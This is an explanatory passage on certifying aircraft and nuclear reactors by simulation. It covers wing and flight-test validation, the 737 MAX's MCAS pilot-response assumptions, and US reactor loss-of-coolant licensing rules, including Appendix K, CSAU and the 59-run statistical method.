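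The A380 result partly supports Safarian. Airbus's model predicted the breaking load to within a few percent, and after the test the company used it to design a repair and assess wings that it never broke. But if EASA had accepted the calculation alone, it would have approved a wing that fell short of the requirement. Safarian's claim is about a *validated* analysis, and until the wing broke, the A380 model had no full-scale validation at the load that mattered. He said that tests would always be needed and that validation should start with the first step of a project.

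One of his own examples involved a longer extrapolation. Boeing needed to show that people in an aircraft with a composite fuselage could survive a hard impact with the ground. The FAA specified an impact speed of 30 feet per second, but the test facility could not lift the fuselage high enough, so the physical test reached only 22. Boeing showed that its simulation matched the test at that speed. Energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at the specified speed has about 86 percent more energy. More parts may crush or break at the higher speed, and the match at 22 feet per second is limited evidence of how those parts would behave. The A380's wing, for example, passed its limit-load trials before it broke at a higher load.

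Airbus wants to rely more on simulation. Harris gives the objective as structural certification "mainly through Virtual Testing", with physical tests validating the simulation more than the structure. He also sets a demanding condition: the model must predict both the deformation at limit load and failure at ultimate load. In *Finite Element Modelling of Very Large Composite Aircraft Wings*, Pinho, Costa and colleagues report that they can run highly detailed models of a full wing up to complete failure. This is a necessary step, but checking whether the model fails at the right load still requires breaking a real wing.

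## Simulated flight in place of flight tests

A ground test shows whether a wing will hold, but regulators also need to know how the aircraft performs in the air and whether a pilot can control it when something breaks. The Stanford engineer Juan Alonso told Button, a journalist at *Aerospace America*, that manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the manoeuvres that certification requires. Simulation could replace some of those flights, but so far regulators have mostly accepted it for small changes to aircraft they have already certified.

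### As accurate as a flight test

In the US, eCFR's *§ 25.21 Proof of compliance* (August 2026 version) requires a manufacturer of large aircraft to show that it meets each flight requirement by testing an aircraft of the type, or by calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". The manufacturer can, for example, fly the aircraft at several weights and balance points and calculate its behaviour at others, if the tests support the inference.

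To show that a calculation is "equal in accuracy" to a test, a company needs to know the error of both. Flight tests have errors too, from slight changes in wind or air density, or from tiny flaws in a wing's leading edge. Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, concede that today's certification process has many uncertainties that nobody has quantified. The main reason to trust the process is that it has produced safe aircraft for decades. A new method has no such record, so its developers have to quantify errors that nobody had to quantify for the old one.

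Alonso, who co-wrote a NASA-sponsored guide to the subject, gave Button two standards. One is that a simulation should be as good as the flight test it replaces. The other, much stricter, is near certainty that the aircraft meets its safety threshold, which Button gives as 99.9999 to 99.99999 percent. To show 99.9999 percent reliability by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, a company would need about 3 million trials without a failure. No flight-test programme comes close to that, so a simulation could match the tests and still fall far short of the second standard.

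### Stall, engine failure and ice

Schaefer, Romero and colleagues note in *Approaches for Quantifying Uncertainties in Computational Modeling for Aerospace Applications* that simulations are most dependable in ordinary cruising flight. But many certification requirements concern flight near an aircraft's limits, where airflow is less predictable.

A wing produces more lift as its angle to the oncoming air increases, up to a point. Beyond that angle the air separates from the upper surface, lift falls and the wing stalls. The slowest speed at which a wing can hold up an aircraft of weight $W$ in level flight is

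$$V_s = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\,S\,C_{L,\max}}},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $S$ the wing area and $C_{L,\max}$ the maximum lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the wing's shape can produce. If a simulation overestimates $C_{L,\max}$ by 5 percent, its predicted stall speed is about 2.5 percent too low. For an aircraft that really stalls at 120 knots, that is an error of 3 knots. Engineers use this coefficient to work out the minimum take-off speed and the runway length, so the error carries over into both.

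The usual design software averages out turbulence, an approach known as RANS. It works well while the air follows the wing. Large-eddy simulation calculates the bigger swirls directly and should be more accurate once the air separates from the wing, but it takes much more computing. Alonso said that the two methods can differ by 10 to 15 percent on maximum lift, which shifts the stall speed by roughly 5 to 7 percent. He estimated that a RANS calculation of a whole aircraft in cruise takes two to four hours on 500 processor cores. A large-eddy simulation near stall would need 10,000 to 100,000 cores to finish in a reasonable time.

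NASA set researchers the goal of predicting maximum lift to within 5 percent, which it treats as the accuracy of a certification flight test. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises specialists' views on the progress at a workshop in May 2025. They agreed that large-eddy methods had improved substantially, but noted that nobody had yet used the main method to make a true prediction for a realistic wing that the field had not already used for validation. For a related series of workshops, research groups had switched from working independently to working together during the year beforehand, which sped up progress but meant that their results weren't really blind predictions.

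At low wing angles, well away from the stall, the newer method often gave worse results than RANS. A company may therefore need different models for different parts of a flight, each with its own validated range. According to the workshop's summary, these methods are not yet ready to be general design tools for industry, "much less" a basis for certification by analysis.

An engine failure makes the problem harder. The working engine pushes one side of the aircraft forward and the pilot uses the rudder to keep the aircraft straight, so air may meet it at an angle and flow differently over each wing. Ice changes the shape and roughness of the wing. A manufacturer that wants approval for flight in icing has to meet most of the flight requirements again with ice on the aircraft. A simulation can be wrong about either the ice or the air flowing over it. At the 2025 workshop, participants were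 still proposing engine failure and icing as topics for future research.

These are also some of the most dangerous conditions to test. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 took off in New Mexico with one engine deliberately throttled back to idle. Gulfstream wanted to show that the jet could climb away safely at a low speed, which would let it use shorter runways. The outer part of a wing stalled a few feet above the ground, the wingtip hit the runway, and all four people aboard died. Button reports that US accident investigators faulted Gulfstream for not checking its target speeds with a simulation or a physics-based analysis, which could have shown that the speeds were too low.

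The crash is a good argument for simulating a dangerous test before flying it, but a weaker one for skipping the test. A rough model may be enough to show that a speed is unsafe, but certifying a speed without flying it requires a model accurate enough to show that it is safe.

### What an applicant has to show

NASA's guide looks mainly at how to close these gaps. Mauery (2021), in *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis*, and eight co-authors set out a 20-year vision for virtual flight and engine testing. Their plan includes a separate line of research on uncertainty quantification, according to Bekemeyer and colleagues. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, published something closer to a checklist in the same year. AIAA's *When Flight Modelling Is Used to Reduce Flight Testing Supporting Aircraft Certification* (2021) recommends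 six tasks. Suppose a company wants to add a radome, a streamlined antenna cover, to the top of an airliner that already has its certificate:

1. Manage the configuration and the process. The company needs to know which radome shape, software version and settings produced each result.
2. Verify the software, as a seat maker does for its crash model.
3. Verify that the engineers applied the model correctly. Sound software still gives a wrong answer if someone enters the wrong airspeed.
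4. Validate the model against measurements, perhaps from a wind tunnel or from flights of the original aircraft.
5. Justify why the analysis is adequate despite its possible errors.
6. Assess whether all of this supports the particular claim of compliance, such as a claim that the radome won't make the aircraft shake.

The AIAA document covers performance, handling, steady loads and aeroelastic stability, which concerns how the structure and the air act on each other. It doesn't endorse any simulation method or set a required accuracy, and it leaves the company and the regulator to decide whether an analysis is good enough.

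Radomes, the covers over aircraft antennas, are a real precedent for replacing flight tests with simulation. Bekemeyer and colleagues write that companies have certified large antenna installations by analysis since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8. Both the FAA and EASA accept airflow simulation as a way to show that an aircraft fitted with a radome still complies with the rule on vibration and buffeting. Boeing's chief aerodynamicist, Rob Gregg, hoped that analysis would eventually replace half of the physical flights. Willem Doeland of EASA said that the agency decides case by case and wants more testing the further a design moves from what the agency knows. He also considered widely used software safer than a manufacturer's in-house program, because more users would have found the bugs.

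Makers of electric air taxis often have no certified parent aircraft to start from. SAE International's *Recommended Practice for Using Modeling and Simulation for Certification of Aircraft* (2025) is mainly for this new class of aircraft, although other manufacturers may use it. It does not cover structural models, electromagnetic interference, or the approval of flight simulators for training pilots. A company that wants to use an approved training simulator as certification evidence has to justify it separately. This is reasonable, because a simulator can be realistic enough to teach a landing but not accurate enough to prove how the aircraft lands.

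In Europe, the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Community has written guidance for helicopters and similar aircraft. Padfield and colleagues published it as a book in 2025, and Bekemeyer and colleagues describe it as covering simulation that supports, extends or replaces flight tests. The guidance does not bind EASA, so a helicopter maker still has to agree its use with the agency.

### Putting a number on the uncertainty

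The AIAA group's 2025 paper proposes a shared test case on which engineers can practise the fifth task. The case is a generic airliner with a radome almost three metres long on top of its fuselage. Engineers must calculate the air loads at a range of speeds, up to a dive at 96 percent of the speed of sound, and then check whether the fittings that hold the radome are strong enough. The result is a reserve factor, the strength of a fitting divided by the load on it, which must be at least 1.

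An estimate of the factor needs to come with its uncertainty. If the best estimate is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that the true factor is at least 1 is about 98 percent, assuming a normal distribution. Bekemeyer and colleagues list 21 sources of uncertainty that could widen or shift that distribution, and ask participants to deal with ten of them. Some are variations in the inputs, such as the stiffness of a joint. Others come from simplifications in the model, or from passing results between the airflow and structural programs.

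One item on the list, which also came up with the falling ball, is estimating how much larger a model's error might be in conditions where nobody has measured it. For example, engineers may have measured the error for air flowing over a simple bump in a wind tunnel but need to know it for a bump on an aircraft. This kind of estimate is hard to avoid, because a company saves a flight test only where it has no flight-test data. The group therefore defines predictive capability as forecasting under conditions for which nobody has validated the model.

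The group leaves out "unknown unknowns" and rare events such as bird strikes, which engineers normally cover with safety factors and physical tests. A bird strike often determines how strong a radome has to be, so the exercise covers only part of a real approval. The group also leaves open how confident a company must be that it meets the rule, which is to be settled in later talks with the authorities. In its seat guidance, the FAA chose 95 percent confidence and turned it into a ceiling on the predicted head injury score. Without such a number, a regulator can't tell whether even a well-calculated 98 percent is enough to approve the radome. The group expects participants to present their results in January 2027.

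### Predicting a modified aircraft from its parent

Denham, Patil and colleagues, in *Framework for Estimating Performance and Associated Uncertainty for Modified Aircraft Configurations*, tested how far flight data from one aircraft can support predictions about a modified version. They compare a computationally light model of the original aircraft with that aircraft's flight tests to get a correction. They then use the same model to estimate what the modification changes.

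As an invented example, suppose the simpler model gives a value of 1.00 for some aerodynamic property of the parent aircraft, flight tests give 1.06, and the simpler model gives 0.95 for the modified aircraft. The tuned method assumes that the correction of 0.06 still applies, so it predicts 1.01, with a narrow error band taken from the corrected model of the parent. The baseline method omits the correction and predicts 0.95, with a wider band based on the uncorrected model's error for the parent. The tuned method is more precise if the two aircraft are alike, while the baseline method's wider band allows for differences between them.

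The team tried both methods on NASA's Generic Transport Model, a research aircraft. For each modification, they ran thousands of simulations with turbulence, drew bounds around the middle 95 percent of the results, and measured how much of the data from a separate manoeuvre fell inside them.

| Modification | Inside the bounds, tuned method | Inside the bounds, baseline method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more mass, spread evenly | 94% | not reported |
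| 10% more mass, small shift in the centre of gravity | 77% | 98% |
| 10% more mass, larger shift in the centre of gravity | 19% | 21% |

With the mass spread evenly, the tuned method worked almost exactly as intended. A small shift in the centre of gravity made its bounds too narrow, but the baseline method's wider bounds were sufficient. With the larger shift, both methods failed badly. Moving the mass had changed how strongly the aircraft resists rotation, an effect the simpler model left out. The error on the parent aircraft did not indicate how large this effect would be, so even the wider bounds were far too narrow.

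The researchers could see the failure only because they had data for the modified aircraft. A company using the method to avoid flight tests wouldn't have that data, so it would need to know in advance that the modification was too large. Denham and colleagues say that how large is too large is still a research question. The seat guidance at least limits how much of a part's strength margin a redesign may use up.

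Even the 94 percent needs some caution, because the "flight test" data came from a more detailed computer simulation, not a real aircraft, and errors that both simulations share would go undetected. The percentage also counts individual moments within a manoeuvre, each much like the next, so it isn't the chance of being right about the next modified aircraft. In a dissertation of the same title, Denham (2022) also applied the method to NASA's X-57, an experimental electric aircraft, and its planned modifications. NASA ended that project in 2023 without flying them, so nobody could check those predictions against flight data.

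### The Boeing 737 MAX

How an aircraft flies depends partly on its pilots, and assumptions about them can be wrong even when the aerodynamic model is right. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At steep wing angles, they tended to push the nose up and make the control column feel too light. Boeing found this problem through analysis and testing, so the aerodynamic model was not the main fault. To correct it, Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Flight tests later showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

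Under 14 CFR 25.21, a manufacturer that relies on an automatic system for acceptable handling must meet additional rules about that system. One of them, § 25.672, requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing therefore had to predict what pilots would do if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down.

Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and immediately pull back on the column, use the trim switches to move the tail back, and switch off the tail's electric motor if the movement continued. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives published a Boeing document according to which the typical reaction time was about four seconds and a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. MCAS took a little over nine seconds to move the tail the full 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who reacted in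 four seconds would face less than half of that movement.

This assumption affected how safe the system had to be. Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning one that adds to the crew's workload or reduces safety margins but that the crew can handle. FAA guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause one. The assumed pilot response could therefore change the acceptable failure rate by a factor of 10,000. It also allowed Boeing to design MCAS to act on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

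That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly on both flights, and the crashes killed 346 people. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The day before that crash, another crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the tail's motor and landed safely. A single reaction time can't represent that range of responses.

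The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had used a flight simulator to test its assumption about how pilots would respond. Boeing's engineers made the tail move as MCAS would move it, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause this. In the accidents, the false reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had in effect validated its model of the pilot for a simpler emergency than the one the crews faced. The crews had to work out what was wrong among all these signals, and the Board found that their responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

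An international panel of aviation authorities convened by the FAA reported the next month that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function, and that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments as the design changed. The FAA knew too little about the system to judge Boeing's work independently. The assumption about pilots was one of several failures, along with reliance on a single sensor and weak oversight. A better airflow simulation would not have corrected any of them. The Safety Board asked the FAA to work with specialists in human performance to develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. A fairer test of MCAS would have fed the false sensor reading into the simulator, let every alarm go off, and timed how long ordinary airline crews took to respond.

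## The calculated core temperature in reactor licensing

In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and water leaves the reactor faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. The owner of a US reactor has to show that the emergency cooling system would cool the core adequately, and does so with a computer model. Airbus could break a wing to check its strength calculation, but nobody cuts the main coolant pipe of a commercial reactor to check the calculated core temperature. The test could destroy the core, and it would cover only one of the many possible breaks.

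The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction shuts down, because radioactive material in it continues to decay. Just after shutdown, this heat is roughly 6 percent of the reactor's full power. For a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts, at a time when the cooling water is pouring out of the break. The emergency system has to get water back into the core before the fuel overheats.

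The fuel pellets sit in thin zirconium-alloy tubes called cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and heat, and the heat speeds up the reaction. The metal also absorbs oxygen and becomes brittle, so the tubes may shatter when emergency water suddenly cools them. According to the NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), rods that stay in their regular array are easier to cool than a rubble pile of fuel and cladding.

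### Limits on calculated values

The regulation that deals with this is 10 CFR 50.46. The July 2026 text in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* has three numerical limits:

- The calculated maximum temperature of the cladding may not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- The calculated oxidation may not exceed 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
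- The calculated amount of hydrogen may not exceed 1 percent of what the cladding around the fuel would produce if all of it reacted.

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and its calculated temperature must stay acceptably low for as long as the fuel needs cooling.

All three numbers are limits on the output of a model. If a company's approved model gives 2,250 °F, the plant breaks the regulation, even if the real core would never have exceeded 1,500 °F. The calculated temperature depends partly on how much power the hottest rods produce, so a model that overestimates the temperature can force the owner to run the reactor at lower power. A model that underestimates it could allow more power than is safe, and normal operation would not reveal the mistake.

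Because the limits apply to a calculation, the regulation also has to define the calculation. Its term "evaluation model" covers the computer programs, the assumptions and input values, the handling of results, and any steps engineers do outside the programs. Some of the definitions are very detailed. For example, if the model predicts that a tube will burst, the company must count oxidation on the inside of the tube from the predicted time of the burst. The company must also calculate enough different pipe breaks to be sure of including the worst one. The largest is a complete break of the biggest pipe in the system, with water escaping from both ends.

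### The 1974 rule and Appendix K

Federal regulators adopted the limits in January 1974, after public hearings in 1973 that *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes as extensive. Engineers were still very unsure how well emergency cooling would work, so the regulators wrote pessimistic assumptions into Appendix K of the regulations. They required every company to use these assumptions rather than submit a realistic estimate with an error band.

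One of those assumptions concerns the heat from radioactive decay. Companies must take the value from an early-1970s industry standard and multiply it by 1.2, so the 180 megawatts above would become 216. Appendix K also limits how far a model may assume that dried-out rods return to an efficient form of boiling, and it specifies how to account for emergency water that escapes through the break without reaching the core.

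In an early study that Boyack and colleagues summarise, engineers removed five pessimistic assumptions one after another and repeated the calculation each time. Removing all five lowered the calculated peak temperature during reflooding, when emergency water rises through the core, by about 700 °F. The earlier peak, which occurs while the original water is still rushing out, barely changed.

A prescribed method is easy to enforce, because the regulator can check whether a company followed it without agreeing on how accurate the model is. But the regulator can't tell from the result how large the safety margin is. Prescribed assumptions can also be wrong in the dangerous direction. Appendix K listed a formula by Dougall and Rohsenow as an acceptable way to calculate how fast heat leaves the cladding. Later research showed that the formula overestimates cooling under some conditions, which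 makes the calculated temperature too low.

In the Federal Register (1988), the NRC struck the formula from the list but let companies keep it in models it had already approved, because comparisons with its own realistic programs showed those models were still very pessimistic overall. A company would lose this permission if it changed its model in ways that lowered the calculated temperature by a net 50 °F or more. This was a reasonable compromise, but it depended on a known error in one part of the model being smaller than the deliberate pessimism elsewhere.

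The research behind the change had been under way since 1974. Boyack and colleagues list several reduced-scale facilities where researchers reproduced large pipe breaks, including Semiscale, which used electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel, and the Loss-of-Fluid Test Facility (LOFT), which had a small reactor of its own. Analysts then simulated the same tests and compared the results. Boyack and colleagues treat these comparisons only as supporting evidence, and write that a simulation program's error in a small facility does not transfer directly to a full-size plant.

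### Realistic models from 1988

The NRC had begun to loosen the method in 1983. The NRC's *Item C-4* explains that, as an interim step, companies could use statistical analysis to justify relaxing every pessimistic assumption except those that Appendix K required by law. In 1985 the agency approved a more realistic method for boiling-water reactors, according to Boyack and colleagues.

The 1988 rule removed the remaining legal obstacle. Companies could keep using Appendix K indefinitely, or they could use a realistic model if they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits. The regulation doesn't specify that level, but the NRC considered the 95th percentile adequate, meaning a temperature that the calculation would stay below 95 percent of the time. The NRC conceded that nobody could determine this probability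 with full mathematical rigour for such a complex calculation, so companies would have to state their simplifying assumptions and the NRC would judge them.

*Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), the NRC's guidance on the second route, says that a model should predict the average of the experimental data instead of a safe upper bound. A company should generally use formulas fitted to experiments only within the range of those experiments. If it extrapolates, it has to estimate how much this could affect the result and include that in the uncertainty. The company still has to assume a severe accident, for example one in which a piece of safety equipment fails at the same time as the pipe.

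The agency's reasons were partly economic. Appendix K was restricting some reactors unnecessarily, and the proposal's background papers discussed power increases of around 5 percent. One commenter called the proposed rule illegal because it rested only on cost savings, and saw nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that large margins had made sense in 1974, when uncertainty was great, and that it could reduce them as the uncertainty shrank. It also argued that the pessimistic method was diverting engineers from more useful safety work.

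But this reply depended on measuring the uncertainty well, and the NRC called its own method for doing so "new and untried". The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the agency, and a second group of specialists reviewed the method. Both were generally favourable, but they noted that nobody had yet demonstrated it on a small pipe break or on the reflooding stage of a large one, and some reviewers doubted that anyone could.

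The NRC answered that it didn't need to finish the demonstration before changing the rule. Companies could use other methods, and the agency wanted its own mainly as an independent check on theirs. Its staff would finish the demonstration by the time they had to review an application, and were "confident that such a demonstration will be successful". This is a weak answer to someone who doubts that the demonstration is possible. The NRC made a better argument elsewhere in the document, that large pipe breaks are so unlikely that the choice between the two methods would have little effect on the risk to the public.

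### Ranking what matters in the accident

The new method was called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, or CSAU. Boyack and colleagues, a team of NRC staff, contractors and consultants, described it in October 1988, a month after the agency published the rule. They applied it to a large pipe break in a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, using a program called TRAC.

The method has 14 steps. The team first specifies the accident and the plant, because a program that is accurate for one accident may be inaccurate for another. Next, experts list the physical processes that occur and rank them by how strongly they affect the result. The purpose is to save effort, since quantifying the uncertainty in every process would take far too many people and computer runs. For the large break, the experts picked out six:

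- the flow of water and steam out of the break
- the heat already stored in the fuel, and how the fuel responds
- the behaviour of the main pumps when a mixture of water and steam passes through them
- steam binding, in which steam pressure slows the emergency water entering the core
- emergency water that bypasses the core and escapes through the break
- gases such as nitrogen that don't condense

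Boyack and colleagues call the ranking process subjective. If the experts wrongly rank something as unimportant, nobody quantifies it. But the ranking table at least records their judgement, so a regulator or rival expert can dispute a particular line. Appendix K's fixed assumptions did not require such a table for a particular plant.

The team then freezes the program so that all the tests apply to the same version. For the same reason, the FAA advises seat makers to validate again after changing software. The documentation has to show where each formula came from and how accurate it is. Next, the team simulates experiments with the frozen program, dividing the test facility into cells in the same way as the reactor. The team compares the results with measurements to calculate the bias, which is the program's average error, and the spread around it.

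Size needs separate treatment because a program can make different errors for small and large vessels. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory found an example in tests of emergency water bypassing the core, in vessels from one-fifteenth to full scale. TRAC predicted that too much water would reach the bottom of the vessel at small scale, which is an optimistic error, and too little at full scale. Correcting the program from the small tests alone would have made the full-scale prediction less accurate.

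### The calculated peaks

In the last steps, the team ran the program repeatedly with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as how well the fuel conducts heat, and obtained 184 calculated peak temperatures. These were too few to cover every combination of inputs, so the team fitted simple formulas, called response surfaces, to the results. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of inputs and used the formulas to estimate the peak temperature for each.

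This calculation couldn't include some known faults in the program. For instance, TRAC had no model of nitrogen dissolved in the water, and it applied one heat-transfer formula incorrectly. Because the program was frozen, the team didn't repair these faults but estimated the effect of each one separately and added it to the result. The temperature peaks three times during the accident, once as the original water escapes and twice during reflooding.

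| Peak cladding temperature (°F) | Water escaping | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1,162 | 978 | 758 |
| 95th percentile | 1,447 | 1,399 | 1,336 |
| Correction for known faults | +110 | +84 | +236 |
| 95th percentile, corrected | 1,557 | 1,483 | 1,572 |

The highest corrected value is 1,572 °F, 628 °F below the legal limit. It comes from the second reflood peak, although that peak is on average the coolest of the three. Uncertainty has grown by that stage of the accident, and the 95th percentile is 578 °F above the average, compared with 285 °F for the first peak. The known faults also have a larger effect by then, and the badly applied formula alone adds 160 °F.

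These figures addressed part of the reviewers' objection because they include the reflooding stage of a large break. They didn't cover a small break, and the team checked only the temperature limit, reasoning that the cladding would stay too cool for oxidation or hydrogen to matter. The team had also developed the method it was demonstrating. Still, with a margin of 628 °F, the reactor would probably have passed even if the uncertainty estimate had been wrong by half.

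### The 59-run rule

Response surfaces are harder to build with more uncertain inputs, because each input can interact with all the others. A simpler method, usually named after the statistician Samuel Wilks, doesn't use response surfaces. The company draws every uncertain input at random from its range and runs the model, 59 times in all. It then compares the highest of the 59 temperatures with the limit.

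The number 59 follows from a short calculation. Let $T_{95}$ be the temperature that the model would stay below in 95 percent of all possible runs. Nobody knows its value. Any single random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it, so the chance that all $n$ runs do so is $0.95^n$. The chance that at least one run reaches $T_{95}$ or higher is therefore $1 - 0.95^n$. To be 95 percent confident that the highest run is at least as high as $T_{95}$, the company needs

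$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4.$$

With 58 runs the confidence is 94.9 percent, just short of 95, and with 59 it is 95.2 percent. One 95 percent figure is the share of possible results that the company wants to cover, and the other is its confidence that 59 runs were enough to cover that share.

The required number of runs doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so 59 runs are enough for five inputs or for fifty. The drawback is that the estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since the highest of 59 runs lies, on average, above about 98 percent of possible results. A single unusual run can also push the estimate over the limit. The company may instead do 93 runs and use the second highest, which gives the same confidence, but it has to choose before it sees the results. If it ran two batches of 59 and reported only the lower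 maximum, its confidence would drop to about 91 percent. The FAA has a similar reason for wanting seat makers to agree on tolerances before they start.

A more serious limitation of the rule is that the 59 runs sample the model's inputs rather than real accidents. If the model leaves out some process that would heat the core by another 200 °F, all 59 results, including the highest, will be 200 °F too low, and more runs won't correct the error. The same problem arises in the National Research Council's example of the weapons stockpile, where an error in the underlying science affects every unit at once.

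The ranges of the inputs can be wrong too. For its seven main inputs, the CSAU team assumed that every value within the range was equally likely, because it found no evidence for any other pattern. If a range was too narrow, the random draws could not include the values it left out. The statement "95 percent probability with 95 percent confidence" is true of the model and its assumed inputs. Whether it is true of the reactor depends on experiments and on whether the experts listed the right processes. The team could allow for dissolved nitrogen, for example, because it knew that TRAC left it out.

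### Reporting errors in an approved model

Models that the NRC has approved sometimes turn out to contain errors. Under 10 CFR 50.46, a company that changes its model, or finds an error in the model or its application, must estimate the effect on the peak cladding temperature. At least once a year, it must report every change or error that affects the temperature. If the effect is more than 50 °F, the company must report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

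Several small errors can add up to a significant one, and the regulation adds their sizes without regard to sign. Suppose a plant's calculated peak is 2,100 °F, and the company finds two errors. Correcting one raises the peak by 40 °F and correcting the other lowers it by 30 °F, so the corrected peak is 2,110 °F, still within the limit. But the sizes of the two changes total 70 °F, so the company has to report them within 30 days. If correcting a single error instead raised the peak by 120 °F, to 2,220 °F, the plant would be out of compliance and the company would have to propose immediate steps to fix this.

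Some commenters objected to these terms after the NRC proposed them in March 1987. They wanted to let errors in opposite directions cancel out, or to report only errors that had made the calculated temperature too low. The NRC refused because a large error in either direction raises doubts about the whole model. Two large errors that cancel for one accident may not cancel for another, but the model would seem almost perfect to an engineer who looked only at the net change.

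Others asked for a threshold of 100 °F. The agency admitted that its choice of 50 °F was "largely judgmental", but it had already raised the figure from the 20 °F used in earlier practice. It also rejected a suggestion that suppliers of replacement fuel be allowed to rely on another company's analyses, because it was concerned that responsibility for correcting any errors found later might be unclear.

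The duty covers construction permits, operating plants, and standard designs that a company has submitted for approval. A company that finds an error in its calculation years later, while the plant is running, must therefore act on it. This makes it easier to justify accepting the original prediction, although the duty only helps with errors that somebody notices.

### Brittle cladding and the 2014 proposal

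Even if the model calculates temperature and oxidation correctly, the limits can be wrong. The 17 percent limit on oxidation is meant to keep the cladding from becoming brittle. If the metal became brittle at 10 percent, an accurate calculation of 15 percent would meet the limit even though the cladding would be brittle.

Research at Argonne National Laboratory, Russia's Kurchatov Institute and the Halden Reactor Project suggested that something like this could happen. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) describes newly found ways in which cladding becomes brittle. Cladding picks up hydrogen during years of normal operation, which makes it lose ductility sooner in an accident. Oxygen can also enter from the inside of the tube. If cladding stays hot for long enough, its protective oxide layer can break down and oxidation then speeds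 up, which the NRC calls breakaway oxidation.

The agency proposed replacing the fixed 17 percent with limits based on measurements of each alloy. Laboratories would measure when the alloy changes from ductile to brittle, and companies would have to keep the calculated temperature and time at high temperature below that point. The cladding also could not stay hot for longer than the measured onset of breakaway oxidation, and companies would have to repeat that measurement periodically. The NRC put the total cost at $35 million. It said the change would maintain the level of protection that it "previously thought would be achieved by the current rule", implicitly admitting that the current rule might not achieve it.

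Twelve years later, the proposal is still not law. The NRC's staff sent a final draft to the agency's commissioners in March 2016, and the commissioners returned it in April 2024. The NRC planned to finish a separate set of rules on fuel with a higher uranium-235 content before deciding whether to do anything more with the proposal. According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency has since merged those rules into its general overhaul of reactor licensing and aimed to publish the final version on 23 November 2026. The July 2026 text of 10 CFR 50.46 still has the 17 percent limit.

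In the meantime, the NRC relies on a plant-by-plant safety assessment that its staff first completed in 2011 and update every year. The agency says that this assessment and the existing limits together adequately protect the public. That may well be true, but the agency no longer relies only on the limits in the regulation to conclude that the plants are safe.

### Ralph Meyer's petition

Ralph Meyer, who had retired from the NRC, wanted a more radical change. In August 2022 he petitioned the agency to drop the temperature and oxidation limits and instead require that no more than 1 percent of fuel rods burst in a small pipe break and no more than 10 percent in a large one. In *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2024), he told the agency that the existing limits "as currently applied, are not effective".

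His main concern was fuel escaping from the rods. During an accident, a rod's metal tube can heat up, swell and burst while it is still ductile. Fuel that has been in a reactor long enough may have crumbled into small pieces, which can fall out through the hole and collect where water can't cool them easily. The temperature and oxidation limits guard against brittle tubes, but a ductile tube can burst without exceeding either limit.

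The NRC accepted much of this when it denied the petition in July 2025. It agreed that the limits don't prevent this kind of rupture, that some fuel would probably escape in a loss-of-coolant accident, and that companies' current analyses don't account for it. Its studies predicted that 1 to 3 percent of the fuel in the core might escape in a large break, at the levels of fuel use it currently allows. The agency considered this little enough that the core as a whole could still be cooled. It acknowledged that cooling could become a problem with more heavily used fuel.

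The NRC objected mainly to Meyer's solution, because he had not provided technical evidence for the figures of 1 and 10 percent and because a limit on bursts would not by itself stop brittle tubes from shattering. Meyer had pointed out that Germany limits the number of burst rods. The NRC replied that the German limit concerns the release of radioactive material, and that Germany also limits temperature and oxidation. Three nuclear companies or owners' groups and the industry's trade association also opposed the petition. Officially, the NRC denied the petition because it preferred a risk-based approach over the fixed limits Meyer proposed.

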